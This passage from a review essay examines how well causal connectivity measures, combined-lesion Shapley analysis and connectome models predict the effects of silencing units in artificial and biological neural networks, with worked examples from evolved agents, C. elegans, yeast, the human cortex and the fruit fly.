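Information flow differs between the two versions because it includes combinations of X and Y that occur only after an intervention. The lesion produces one of these combinations whenever the coin shows 1. Here, information flow ranks the two deficits correctly, while the observational measure can't distinguish them.

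In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) cut a connection instead of setting a unit. They distinguish cutting a link from *ignoring* it, using the example of a vaccine that works less well in older people, who are also more likely to request it. Ignoring the link means calculating the risk of infection at each age without looking at who received the vaccine. Cutting it means giving out the same number of doses at random. Older people's higher vaccination rate still affects the result when the link is ignored, but not when it is cut.

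Granger causality can overlook a link because the restricted model lets the remaining variables stand in for the missing one. Janzing and colleagues instead cut the connection and feed the receiving end random values, drawn with the input's usual frequencies but independently of everything else. They define the link's strength as the difference between the resulting distribution and the original. They proved that this strength is never smaller than the conditional mutual information, and that the two are equal when the causes are independent.

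For an output that is a weighted sum of Gaussian signals plus Gaussian noise, their definition gives a strength of

½ ln(1 + *w*²*s*² / *σ*²),

where *w* is the input's weight, *s*² its variance and *σ*² the noise variance. Unlike *F*, this doesn't shrink when inputs are correlated. Converting it to a rise in error, as we did for *F*, gives *w*²*s*², which is exactly the immediate rise from holding the input at its average value.

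Applying the same conversion to information flow lets us compare the measures on the earlier examples:

| Example | Rise implied by conditional *F* | Rise implied by information flow | Rise implied by cutting the link | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant inputs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hidden common cause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Balancing robot | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 after one step, 255 after 20 |

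(For information flow, the other direct causes of the output are set. Ay and Polani defined the measure for units with a finite number of states, but expected it to extend to continuous ones.)

Both interventional measures correct the errors for redundant inputs and hidden causes, provided the analyst knows the true connections and weights. Neither detects the steady input, because both replace its value with values it normally takes, and it takes only one. Janzing and colleagues discuss an alternative called channel capacity, which could detect the steady input because it measures the strongest dependence that a connection could carry with any pattern of input. They prefer not to use it because it can depend on input values that rarely or never occur, which are hard to study from limited data. But those values matter for predicting lesion effects, because a lesion sets the input to zero,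 which may be a value it never normally takes.

The balancing robot shows another weakness of information flow. Setting the lean fixes the command, so there is nothing left to randomise and the flow is zero. Janzing and colleagues make the same criticism with the example of a gate whose two inputs are always equal. Their own measure gives the correct rise after one step, but predicting the eventual rise of 255 requires simulating the loop, because each uncorrected lean leads to a larger one.

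Information flow also lacks a chain rule, so an analyst cannot split the total flow from two inputs into the flow from one and the additional flow from the other. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes a revised measure that has a chain rule, but leaves extending the measure to more general networks for later work.

### Information transfer and causal effect

Transfer entropy and information flow can differ when two units copy each other. If one starts at 0 and the other at 1, both alternate between the two values forever. Ay and Polani point out that the recording would be the same if the units were unconnected and each flipped its own value at every step. Transfer entropy is zero in both networks, because each unit's past already predicts its future. Information flow is one bit in the copying network and zero in the unconnected one. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational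 biological time series* lists mutual copying as a known failure of Granger causality and attributes the missed links to the lack of randomness.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that transfer entropy and information flow are both legitimate measures, but that neither can substitute for the other. Transfer entropy measures what we gain by knowing the state of a source, which they call information transfer, while information flow measures what would happen if we changed that state, which they call causal effect. A lesion changes the source, so information flow is the relevant measure for predicting deficits.

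They compared the measures in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each take the value 0 or 1. All the cells update together, each following the same rule based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The rule produces a repeating background crossed by moving patterns called gliders.

For influence from a cell to its right-hand neighbour, Lizier and Prokopenko found the following averages:

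| Measure | Average (bits) |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given 16 past states of the target | 0.080 |
| The same, also given the target's other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, given one past state of the target and its other neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

The first two values are low mainly because the background cells repeat every few steps. A long enough history of a cell predicts its next state without data from its neighbours, so transfer entropy is almost zero there. But the cells still depend on their neighbours. Changing a neighbour would change the pattern, and information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders because a cell's own past doesn't predict what is about to arrive.

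Likewise, in rhythmic circuits like the crab's, a unit can have low transfer entropy because the rhythm is regular, even if removing that unit would destroy the rhythm.

The match between 0.521 and 0.523 shows that transfer entropy, which needs only recordings, can come very close to the causal effect when it is computed with a short history and the right neighbours. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend including only those past states of the target that directly affect its next state, "no more, no less". This conflicts with the usual advice to include enough past steps to predict the target well. An analyst interested in lesions may therefore want a shorter history than one interested in prediction, as long as it still covers the real delays.

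The approximation also depends on which combinations of states occur. Lizier and Prokopenko borrow a well-known example in which a fire can be started by a short circuit near flammable material or by an overturned stove. If nobody ever observes a short circuit near flammable material without another trigger present, transfer entropy can't reveal that short circuits cause fires. The redundant inputs pose the same problem, because no recording shows one active without the other.

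### When observation is all there is

Some neuroscientists argue that even perfect prediction is different from causation. One unit's activity can predict another's perfectly without affecting it, as when a hidden common cause drives both. Knowing the rule for every unit lets us predict everything a network will do, but they argue that it doesn't identify every cause. In the XOR example from the previous section, the two inputs together determine the output completely, although neither has any effect on average. These neuroscientists count the pair as a cause in its own right, which a list of single-unit effects would omit.

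The first point is decisive for lesions. The second is more about how to define a cause, because someone who knows every unit's rule can simulate any lesion without deciding whether pairs of units count as causes. It is still a practical reason to be suspicious of rankings that score each unit separately.

Supporters of observational methods can accept most of this. Experimenters often can't silence a unit, especially in people, and a prediction from recordings may be better than none. In *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, Eichler (2012) treats a Granger link as evidence that one series is *potentially* causal for another. Eichler defines actual causation by how an intervention at one moment affects the system later, and gives criteria for when that effect can be worked out from the data.

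A standard method for doing so is the back-door adjustment, which uses other recorded variables *u* to remove the influence of common causes:

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *P*(*y* | *x*, *u*) *P*(*u*).

If someone had recorded the hidden signal in the earlier example, this formula would correctly show that *x* has no effect on *y*. It would work only if *x* sometimes departed from that signal, since otherwise the necessary combinations of *x* and *u* would never occur. The analyst also has to know enough about the wiring to choose *u*.

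*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that if little information flows from the rest of a system to a set of variables, observing those variables and setting them give similar results. Lesion predictions from recordings should therefore be most reliable for inputs that the rest of the network barely influences, such as a sensor whose signal doesn't depend on the animal's movements, and least reliable for units deep inside a feedback loop. Even for an isolated sensor, the prediction applies only to values the sensor normally takes.

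*Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology*, a 2026 study of how cells influence their neighbours in tissue, describes Granger links as hypotheses to prioritise for experiments. But an experimenter who tests only the highest-ranked units would miss low-*F* units that supply an essential steady input or balancing command. It would be worth reserving a few lesions for units with a low *F*, particularly those that are constantly active or part of a loop that keeps behaviour stable.

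## What do combined lesions reveal that single lesions miss?

A single lesion can be a misleading test of a prediction because the deficit does not always show how much a unit matters. If two units do the same job, removing either one may cause no deficit, even though removing both would severely impair performance. A causal graph that correctly shows a strong link from one of them to the output would then look wrong. Researchers who evolved networks to control simulated animals encountered this problem around 2000 and began to lesion units in combination.

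### Evolved foragers

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) evolved networks of 15 to 50 neurons that steered an agent around a walled grid. Poison was spread all over the grid, but food was only in one corner. The agent could sense its own square and the three ahead of it, but could tell food from poison only on its own square. It lived for 150 steps, and its score was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, divided by the food available.

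The best agents explored in straight lines until they reached the food, then grazed, turning to inspect anything beside them. In the successful networks, a single "command neuron" controlled this switch. The researchers found it by clamping neurons (holding them at a fixed value). When they held the command neuron on, the agent explored even when surrounded by food, and when they held it off, the agent grazed wherever it was.

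Since the team already understood these networks fairly well, they could use them to check a method for measuring each neuron's importance. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, introduced the Performance Prediction Algorithm, which predicts the performance of a lesioned network as

*f*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>i</sub>*),

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if neuron *i* is intact and 0 if it isn't, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's contribution, and *f* is a smooth curve that never falls as its input rises. The algorithm starts with random contributions and the measured performance of a sample of lesioned networks. It then alternates between fitting *f* and adjusting the contributions until the predictions stop improving.

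The researchers first tested the algorithm on a ten-neuron network they had designed to mislead single-lesion and correlation analyses. Single lesions missed the importance of three neurons because other parts of the network could compensate for their loss. Ranking neurons by how well their activity correlated with performance placed another neuron high, though it had no significant effect on performance. The algorithm avoided both errors after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with the actual results at 0.998. For three evolved foragers, the correlations were all above 0.99.

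Part of this success may come from the range of the tests, which included nearly intact networks and networks with almost nothing left, and these are easy to tell apart. The algorithm also has to learn from other lesions, whereas Seth's method needs only a recording of the intact network. Still, the ten-neuron example shows that lesioning every unit one at a time can miss units that matter. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that even simple neuronal systems require combined lesions.

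### The Shapley value

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fitted contributions with the Shapley value from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The resulting method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), doesn't require a curve like *f*, and each unit has only one correct value.

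Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, set out how lesions fit into the theory. The units are the players. For any set of units *S*, *v*(*S*) is the network's performance when the units in *S* are intact and all the others are missing. The Shapley value of unit *i* in a network of *n* units is

*γ<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*n*!) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> [*v*(*S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*))],

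where *R* runs over all *n*! orders of the units, and *S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the set of units that come before *i* in the order *R*. Even 19 units have about 10<sup>17</sup> orders, so in practice the experimenter samples them:

1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Lesion all of them and measure performance.
3. Restore the units one at a time in the chosen order, measuring performance after each. Credit each change in performance to the unit just restored.
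4. Repeat with new random orders and average each unit's credits.

The values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every unit removed. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit whose removal never changes performance gets zero.

A single lesion compares the intact network with one that lacks only unit *i*. In the procedure above, this comparison occurs only when the experimenter restores *i* last, which happens in one of every *n* orders. The deficit from a single lesion therefore has a weight of only 1/*n* in the Shapley value. On average, half of the other units are still missing when the experimenter restores *i*.

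Three pairs of units show how far the two measures can diverge. The last column gives the interaction measure Fakhar and Hilgetag used, which is the value of the pair treated as one unit, minus the value of each unit when the other is missing. A negative interaction means the units overlap, and a positive one means they contribute more together than separately.

| Pair | Both intact | Without *i* | Without *j* | Without both | Single-lesion deficits (*i*, *j*) | Shapley values (*i*, *j*) | Interaction |
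|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Paradoxical | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| Opposed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |

In the interchangeable pair, restoring the first unit raises performance from 0 to 1, and restoring the second adds nothing. Each unit is restored first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is 0.5, even though lesioning it alone does not reduce performance.

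In the paradoxical pair, *j* disrupts the task unless *i* suppresses it. If *i* is restored first, performance stays at 1 throughout. If *j* is restored first, performance drops from 1 to 0, and restoring *i* then brings it back to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are 0.5 for *i* and −0.5 for *j*. Single lesions show that *i* matters, but they don't reveal that it matters because *j* is disruptive.

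In a paradoxical lesion effect, a lesion of *j* restores performance that a lesion of *i* had impaired. The best-known example in animals is the Sprague effect. Damage to certain visual areas on one side of the brain makes a cat neglect the opposite half of its visual field, and a second lesion on the other side of the brain can reverse the neglect.

A pair of opposed units shows that the Shapley value can mislead too. Suppose two motor units pull a head left and right with equal force, and the task is to face forward. Losing one unit turns the head, while losing both leaves it straight. Adding a unit changes performance by −1 when the other is absent and by 1 when it is present. These average to a Shapley value of zero, as if the unit didn't matter. An experimenter planning a single lesion would predict its effect much better from the single-lesion deficits. The Performance Prediction Algorithm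 can't represent this pair either, because no rising curve can give high scores to both the intact network and the one missing both units, but low scores to the networks missing one.

### Filling in the missing combinations

Experiments on animals rarely cover more than a few of the possible combinations of lesions. Kaufman and colleagues analysed an earlier study of the worm *C. elegans*, in which researchers had destroyed sensory neurons with a laser and measured how well the worms found attractive chemicals. Eight pairs of neurons give 256 combinations, but the data covered only 31. Kaufman and colleagues estimated the rest with a statistical model. When they left out one measurement at a time and predicted it from the others, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical.

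The ASE pair had the highest value for all four chemicals, in line with the original study. The ASH pair had a negative value, so worms would on average find the chemicals more successfully without it. This fits other experiments in which ASH helped worms avoid toxins. The agreement matters because the results for about seven-eighths of the combinations used to calculate the value are estimates. Errors in those estimates tend to cancel out in the average, but only if the model isn't biased.

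A single number per unit also discards information about which units work together. Kaufman and colleagues therefore summarised some of their results in a formula instead. For five yeast genes involved in repairing DNA, the predicted survival after ultraviolet damage was

*e*(0.26*d* + 0.17*c* + 0.12*a* + 0.2*cd* + 0.15*ad* + 0.1*ac*),

where each letter is 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is missing. (The fifth gene, *b*, made too little difference to appear.) Losing *e* reduces survival to zero, losing *d* reduces it from 1 to 0.39, and losing both *a* and *d* reduces it to 0.17. The formula gives predictions for single and combined deletions alike, although it becomes unwieldy if many interactions matter.

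### The Space Invaders network

The network that Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved to play Space Invaders has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, which together show which way a laser beam is moving. Six output neurons represent the available actions, and the network performs the action whose neuron is most active. The remaining neuron lies between the inputs and outputs. The intact network averaged 337 points, far below the human average of 1,652. But its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the game and to 129 when the researchers shuffled its weights, both close to the score for random play.

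The inputs have negative labels, and the two whose loss sharply lowered the score are −1 and −9. The researchers also cut the connections one at a time and traced the importance of these inputs to the connections −1 → 4 and −9 → 2. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, but silencing neuron 0 altogether, which removes this connection and ten others, had almost no effect.

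For the combined lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection had a high positive value. Input −4 had a negative value, which they traced to its connection to neuron 0, although cutting that connection alone had made little difference. With single lesions, neurons 4 and −5 had instead appeared to be the ones that hindered the network.

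In the circuit responsible, input −4 excites neuron 0, the output for "no action", and neuron 0 inhibits itself through a self-connection. This inhibition normally keeps neuron 0's activity low enough for other actions to be selected. Without the self-connection, input −4 raises that activity until "no action" is selected too often and the agent freezes. Cutting the connection from −4 as well removes the excitation, and the score recovers. Cutting only the connection from −4 is harmless because the self-connection then has no excitation to counteract. In the table of pairs, the self-connection is *i* and the input from −4 is *j*.

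The timing of the inputs makes the freezing worse. Input −1 drives output 4, one of the actions the intact network chooses most often. Input −1 tends to become less active when input −4 becomes more active, so output 4 weakens just as neuron 0 becomes more active.

The strongest positive interaction among all pairs of connections was also in this circuit, between neuron 0's self-connection and its input from −4. Fakhar and Hilgetag found several other paradoxical effects in the network, although the number depends on a threshold they call arbitrary. The weights were fixed, so paradoxical effects can occur without the surviving parts relearning anything. The evolved solution is wasteful, since deleting the connection from −4 would have been simpler than adding inhibition to cancel it. Networks shaped by evolution may contain many connections that cancel others in this way.

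This explanation is convincing for the connections but incomplete for the neurons. Silencing neuron 0 always removes both its self-connection and its input from −4, and according to the circuit, removing both is harmless. The neuron's high Shapley value must therefore come mainly from combinations in which other neurons are also missing. The circuit doesn't show what neuron 0 contributes in those cases. Calling neuron 0 the network's most important neuron is reasonable if importance means average contribution over all combinations, but removing it alone would cause almost no deficit.

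All of this comes from one network, the best of 32 candidates, and other networks may solve the same task differently. In *Evolved Sensor Fusion and Dissociation in an Embodied Agent*, Bongard evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged walker that had to approach a chemical source, then lesioned all the sensors of one type at once. Removing the touch sensors abolished walking in networks from three separate evolutionary runs. Removing the joint-angle sensors shortened the walk in only one of the three networks. Bongard suggests that the affected network's use of these sensors for walking was an accident of its evolutionary history.

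### What the results mean for connectivity-based prediction

Fakhar and Hilgetag also asked whether lesions that disturb functional connectivity do more harm. They computed the correlation between the activities of every pair of neurons in the intact network, recomputed it after each single lesion, and added up the absolute changes. For both neurons and connections, lesions that caused a larger total change also lowered the score more. But the total change was unrelated to the Shapley values.

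The first finding shows that two consequences of the same lesion tend to go together. It doesn't predict lesion effects from functional connectivity, because the measure requires recordings from both before and after the lesion. The measure also uses ordinary correlation, which has no direction, instead of Granger causality.

The second finding is that measures based on the same single lesions can miss the same things, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they have found the most important units. In this network, the ranking by change in connectivity agreed with the single-lesion ranking, but both missed the role of neuron 0 and its input from −4.

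Granger causality computed from an intact network is unlikely to predict Shapley values either. In the Shapley value of one of 19 neurons, the cases with at most one other neuron missing have a total weight of only 2/19, or about 11%. The rest of the value depends on states that the intact network may never enter. Shapley rankings are therefore not a fair test of predictions about single lesions, because they are based mostly on heavily damaged networks.

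The right test therefore depends on what the analyst is trying to predict. For the effect of losing one unit from an otherwise healthy network, it is the single-lesion deficit, even if that deficit reveals little about the unit's role. Combined lesions are the better test if the prediction concerns more extensive damage, such as a stroke, or if the analyst wants to claim that a unit plays no part in a task. They are also useful when the analysis finds a strong causal link but lesioning the unit does no harm, because they can show whether the link is false or another unit is compensating.

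Recordings can suggest which units to lesion together. If two inputs each have a large pairwise *F* onto the output, but a small conditional *F* when the model also includes the other, they carry much the same signal. Silencing both will show how much the output depends on that signal. Paradoxical effects are harder to predict from recordings. While the self-connection keeps neuron 0 quiet, a recording shows little of what input −4 would do if that connection were lost. Causal connectivity analysis also cannot score the self-connection, whose loss did the most damage, because it always includes a unit's own past in the model and tests only the influence of other units.

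### From performance to influence

To measure one unit's influence on another with MSA, the experimenter lesions combinations of units other than the target and records the target's activity instead of a task score. *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022) applied this to an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights. One node's influence on another was largely independent of the wiring between them when the network's settings suited its task, but the wiring determined the influence when the settings were poor.

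A talk on the same work, ICNS Hamburg's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, adds that every node could influence the others even though the network had few connections. Much of this influence passed through intermediate nodes. It was therefore more useful to measure how strongly one node affected another than whether it did. A graph that keeps every significant link also doesn't separate strong influences from weak ones, which is another reason to rank inputs by the size of *F*.

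Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues extended the analysis to models of the human cortex in *A General Framework for Characterizing Optimal Communication in Brain Networks* (2025). They combined a wiring map from 70 healthy people with equations for each region's activity, then simulated about seven billion combinations of lesions. As in the echo state network, regions influenced others they were not directly connected to. The strongest influence came from highly interconnected hubs, mostly on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres.

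In contrast to the echo state result, the wiring seemed to matter more than the behaviour of individual regions. Replacing the equations with nonlinear ones, or with a more realistic model of neuron populations, produced nearly the same map of influences. The two studies used different networks and addressed different questions, so neither result establishes how closely influence follows wiring in general. The cortical maps also come from simulated lesions, so their predictions about brains still need testing with real interventions.

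### Cost and sampling

The number of combinations doubles with every additional unit. Nineteen neurons have 524,288 combinations, which a fast simulation could cover completely, but 51 connections have more than two quadrillion. Sampling makes the problem manageable because its accuracy doesn't depend directly on network size. If a unit's credit has a standard deviation of 200 points across random orders, the average over 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 6 points, whether the network has 19 units or 19,000. With 100 orders, the number Fakhar and Hilgetag used for interactions, the standard error is 20 points.

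Each order still requires measuring performance once for every unit restored. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* adapted the method to larger evolved networks, where measuring every combination is impractical. *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit, 2025) applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters by the paper's count. The units were the model's 256 "experts", subnetworks, only a few of which process any given piece of text. A single order therefore requires testing up to 256 lesioned versions of the model.

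Some of the experts were redundant, which gives combined lesions an advantage over single ones. But an expert is a very large unit, and applying the same procedure to individual neurons would multiply the number of measurements by thousands. Even 1,000 lesion orders seems impractical in an animal, so for biological brains the method will probably depend on models that predict the effects of untested combinations.

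### The choice of score

Shapley values depend on how the experimenter scores the task, even when two scores seem equivalent. Suppose that a network with units A, B and C has the following errors:

| Intact units | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None, only B, or only C | 100 | 10 |
| Only A, or A and B | 81 | 9 |
| A and C | 9 | 3 |
| B and C, or all three | 0 | 0 |

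The last column is just the square root of the one before, so both put the networks in the same order from best to worst. We can now compare the lesion rankings, counting any reduction in error as a gain:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion deficit, mean squared error | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| Single-lesion deficit, root mean squared error | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley value, mean squared error | 24.7 | 19.7 | 55.7 |
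| Shapley value, root mean squared error | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

Single lesions rank the units C, B, A whether the score is the squared error or its root. The Shapley value ranks A above B for the squared error but below B for the root. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, which occur mostly when several units are missing, and A is the only unit that helps by itself. Someone comparing Shapley values with predictions from a causal graph should therefore choose the score before seeing either ranking.

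A unit that is essential for a moment and redundant the rest of the time may have a low contribution when it is calculated for the whole task. Fakhar and colleagues therefore calculated contributions separately at each time step, which shows when each unit affects the output.

### Contribution and mechanism

Measuring a unit's contribution precisely doesn't show what the unit does. Fakhar and Hilgetag say this about the Shapley value, and they had to examine the activity of neurons 0, 4, −1 and −4 to work out why the network froze. The combined lesions were useful because they narrowed the search to a few neurons and connections. Single lesions can have the same limitation, as in a well-known study that removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor.

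The Performance Prediction Algorithm gave the foragers' command neuron a high contribution in all three evolved networks, but a high contribution doesn't show whether a neuron detects food, drives the legs or does something else. The researchers held the neuron on as well as off, watched where the agent went, and learned that it switched the agent between exploring and grazing.

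## Can a wiring diagram predict what silencing a neuron will do?

Inferring connections from activity produces false links and misses real ones, but researchers can also trace connections in the tissue. A connectome is a complete map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses through which they signal. Researchers can build a simulation from this map, delete a neuron, and see how the output changes. These simulations have often correctly predicted which neurons a particular behaviour depends on, but they have been much less accurate in predicting how strongly one neuron affects another.

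### Lesions in a model of the human cortex

Nobody has traced every neuron in a human brain, so Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, used a coarser map of the connections among 998 patches of cortex. They built it from diffusion scans, which reveal bundles of nerve fibres, of five healthy men. They then simulated brain scans using equations for the average activity of the neurons in each patch.

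Each lesion removed 50 neighbouring patches, about 5% of the cortex. Alstott and colleagues ran the model five times with each lesion and counted the pairs of surviving patches whose correlation differed significantly from that in the intact model. Two sets of runs without any lesion differed in only 91 of nearly 500,000 pairs. Lesions of the same size had very different effects:

| Centre of the lesion (right hemisphere) | Pairs that changed |
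|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex, on the midline | 26,384 |
| Superior frontal cortex | 21,448 |
| Superior temporal cortex | 11,253 |
| Precuneus, on the midline towards the back | 8,694 |
| Motor cortex | 1,851 |
| Visual cortex | 1,621 |
| Supramarginal gyrus, at the side | 830 |

Alstott and colleagues then tested whether properties of the removed region predicted the size of the disturbance across 22 lesions. One property was centrality, which is high for patches that lie on many of the network's shortest paths. Another was overlap with the default mode network, a group of areas identified in earlier brain scans.

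| Property of the lesion | Correlation with changes in all pairs | Correlation with changes in surviving pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of connections of the removed patches | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Connections lost between the region and the rest of the brain | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Average path length in the remaining network | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Total centrality of the removed patches | 0.72 | 0.43 |
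| Share of the default mode network removed | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Among pairs of surviving patches, centrality predicts no better than a simple count of connections, and each of the four wiring measures explains only about a fifth of the variation. Centrality looks much better in the middle column because that column includes pairs in which one patch no longer exists, and those correlations disappear by definition. The best predictor was the default mode network, which researchers had found from activity, not wiring.

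The model also doesn't simulate behaviour, so a large disturbance in it doesn't necessarily mean a large deficit. Removing visual cortex changed little elsewhere in the model, but patients with such damage lose much of their sight. The model doesn't include recovery either. *Whole-Brain Network Models* (Pathak, Roy and Banerjee, 2022) describes later stroke models in which the surviving regions can adjust their firing rates.

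Some evidence from real neurons supports the idea that well-connected units matter most to overall activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) cites experiments on the worm in which inhibiting several highly connected "hub" neurons disrupted correlations across the brain. This result concerns activity, and using wiring to predict a change in an animal's behavior is a harder test.

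### Counting the muscles a worm can control

In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) used the worm's wiring diagram to predict how silencing neurons would affect its response to touch. A worm backs away from a gentle touch near the head and moves forward after one near the tail. The diagram contains 279 neurons and 95 muscles, connected so densely that removing any one class of neurons still leaves a path from the touch sensors to the muscles. Tracing paths therefore can't show which classes matter.

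Yan and colleagues instead calculated how many muscles the touch sensors could control *independently*. Suppose that one neuron, with activity *x*<sub>1</sub>, drives two muscles:

d*x*<sub>2</sub>/d*t* = *a* *x*<sub>1</sub> and d*x*<sub>3</sub>/d*t* = *b* *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Whatever the neuron does, *x*<sub>3</sub> changes by *b*/*a* times as much as *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the neuron can't move the two muscles independently even though its signal reaches both. Moving them independently would take a second neuron with its own signal. In general, *m* neurons can independently control at most *m* of the muscles they connect to.

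For the whole worm, the linear model is d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *A* contains the connections and *B* specifies which neurons receive the touch signals *u*. If *C* selects the muscles, the number of independently controllable muscles is the rank of the matrix [*CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B*, …], meaning the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The calculation requires knowing which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs.

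Yan and colleagues predicted that a neuron matters for movement if removing it lowers the number of controllable muscles. In their model of the intact worm, 89 of the 95 muscles were controllable. They removed each of 103 neuron classes from the model and found nine whose removal lowered that number. A second analysis, of control over the motor neurons instead of the muscles, added three more classes. Earlier experiments had implicated 11 of these 12 classes in movement.

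The exception was one neuron in the tail, PDB. It is one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles, so without it the number of controllable muscles in the group falls from five to four. Yan and colleagues destroyed PDB with a laser and filmed the worms. Normal worms make most of their deep turns towards the belly. Worms given a sham procedure made 82% of their deep turns in that direction, compared with 64% for worms without PDB.

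The method also distinguished between neurons of the same class. The six DD motor neurons have similar wiring, but the model predicted that only the loss of DD04, DD05 or DD06 would matter. Towards the tail, 13 motor neurons supply 15 muscles, so losing one reduces control. Further forward, 27 neurons supply 16 muscles, and the 26 left after losing one are still enough to control them. When Yan and colleagues tested four of the six DD neurons, removing DD04 or DD05 reduced movement of the tail, while removing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect.

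All five new predictions, including the one for PDB, held. If each were a coin toss, that would happen one time in 32. The four DD results also show that the method can pick out harmless lesions within a class. But the study didn't lesion most of the 91 classes that the model predicted to be harmless. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018), by much of the same team, names two classes, SMB and RIV, that the method missed even though removing them has clear effects.

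The method also doesn't predict the size of the deficit. Losing control over a muscle means that it can no longer move independently of some other muscle, and this change may be hard to see. Towlson and colleagues point out that worms with a mutation that severely weakens signalling from all neurons move very abnormally, yet usually fall within the normal range on the posture measurements. Finding no effect on those measurements is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

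### Simulating a fly's brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if input from other neurons raises its voltage to −45. When it fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The neurotransmitter it is predicted to release determines whether it raises the voltage (an excitatory effect) or lowers it (an inhibitory one). The only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse. With the values Shiu and colleagues used, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

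A hungry fly that tastes sugar or water extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. To predict which neurons this response depends on, Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model at eight rates from 50 to 120 spikes per second, then silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn. They counted a neuron as necessary if silencing it reduced MN9's firing by at least 20% at any of the eight activation rates. Silencing generally had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal has more alternative routes to MN9.

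Earlier experiments had found five cell types that flies need to respond to sugar, and the model identified three of them. Shiu and colleagues used the same 80% threshold to make predictions for water, then tested them by silencing neurons with light. They also activated 106 cell types one at a time and checked whether the proboscis moved.

| Prediction | Cell types tested | Predictions that held |
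|---|---|---|
| Activation moves the proboscis | 11 | 10 (91%) |
| Activation does not move it | 95 | 91 (96%) |
| Silencing impairs the response to water | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Silencing does not impair it | 5 | 4 (80%) |

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 testable predictions held. Of the 164, 106 came from the activation experiment, in which few cell types caused movement. Always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of the 106 (87%), compared with the model's 95%. Excluding this experiment, 84% of the model's predictions held.

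For silencing and water alone, nine of 11 predictions held. Six of the 11 cell types were necessary, and choosing six at random would get at least nine predictions right about 7% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A separate control shows that the connection strengths in the map matter. With the real strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second always made MN9 fire, but after random shuffling of the strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

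Shiu and colleagues also applied the model to the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. They silenced each responsive neuron in the simulation and found three, besides the output neuron itself, whose silencing reduced the output by more than 20%. All three belonged to types already linked to grooming, and earlier experiments had shown that flies at least partly need two of those types to groom. The new experiments on this circuit activated neurons but did not silence them.

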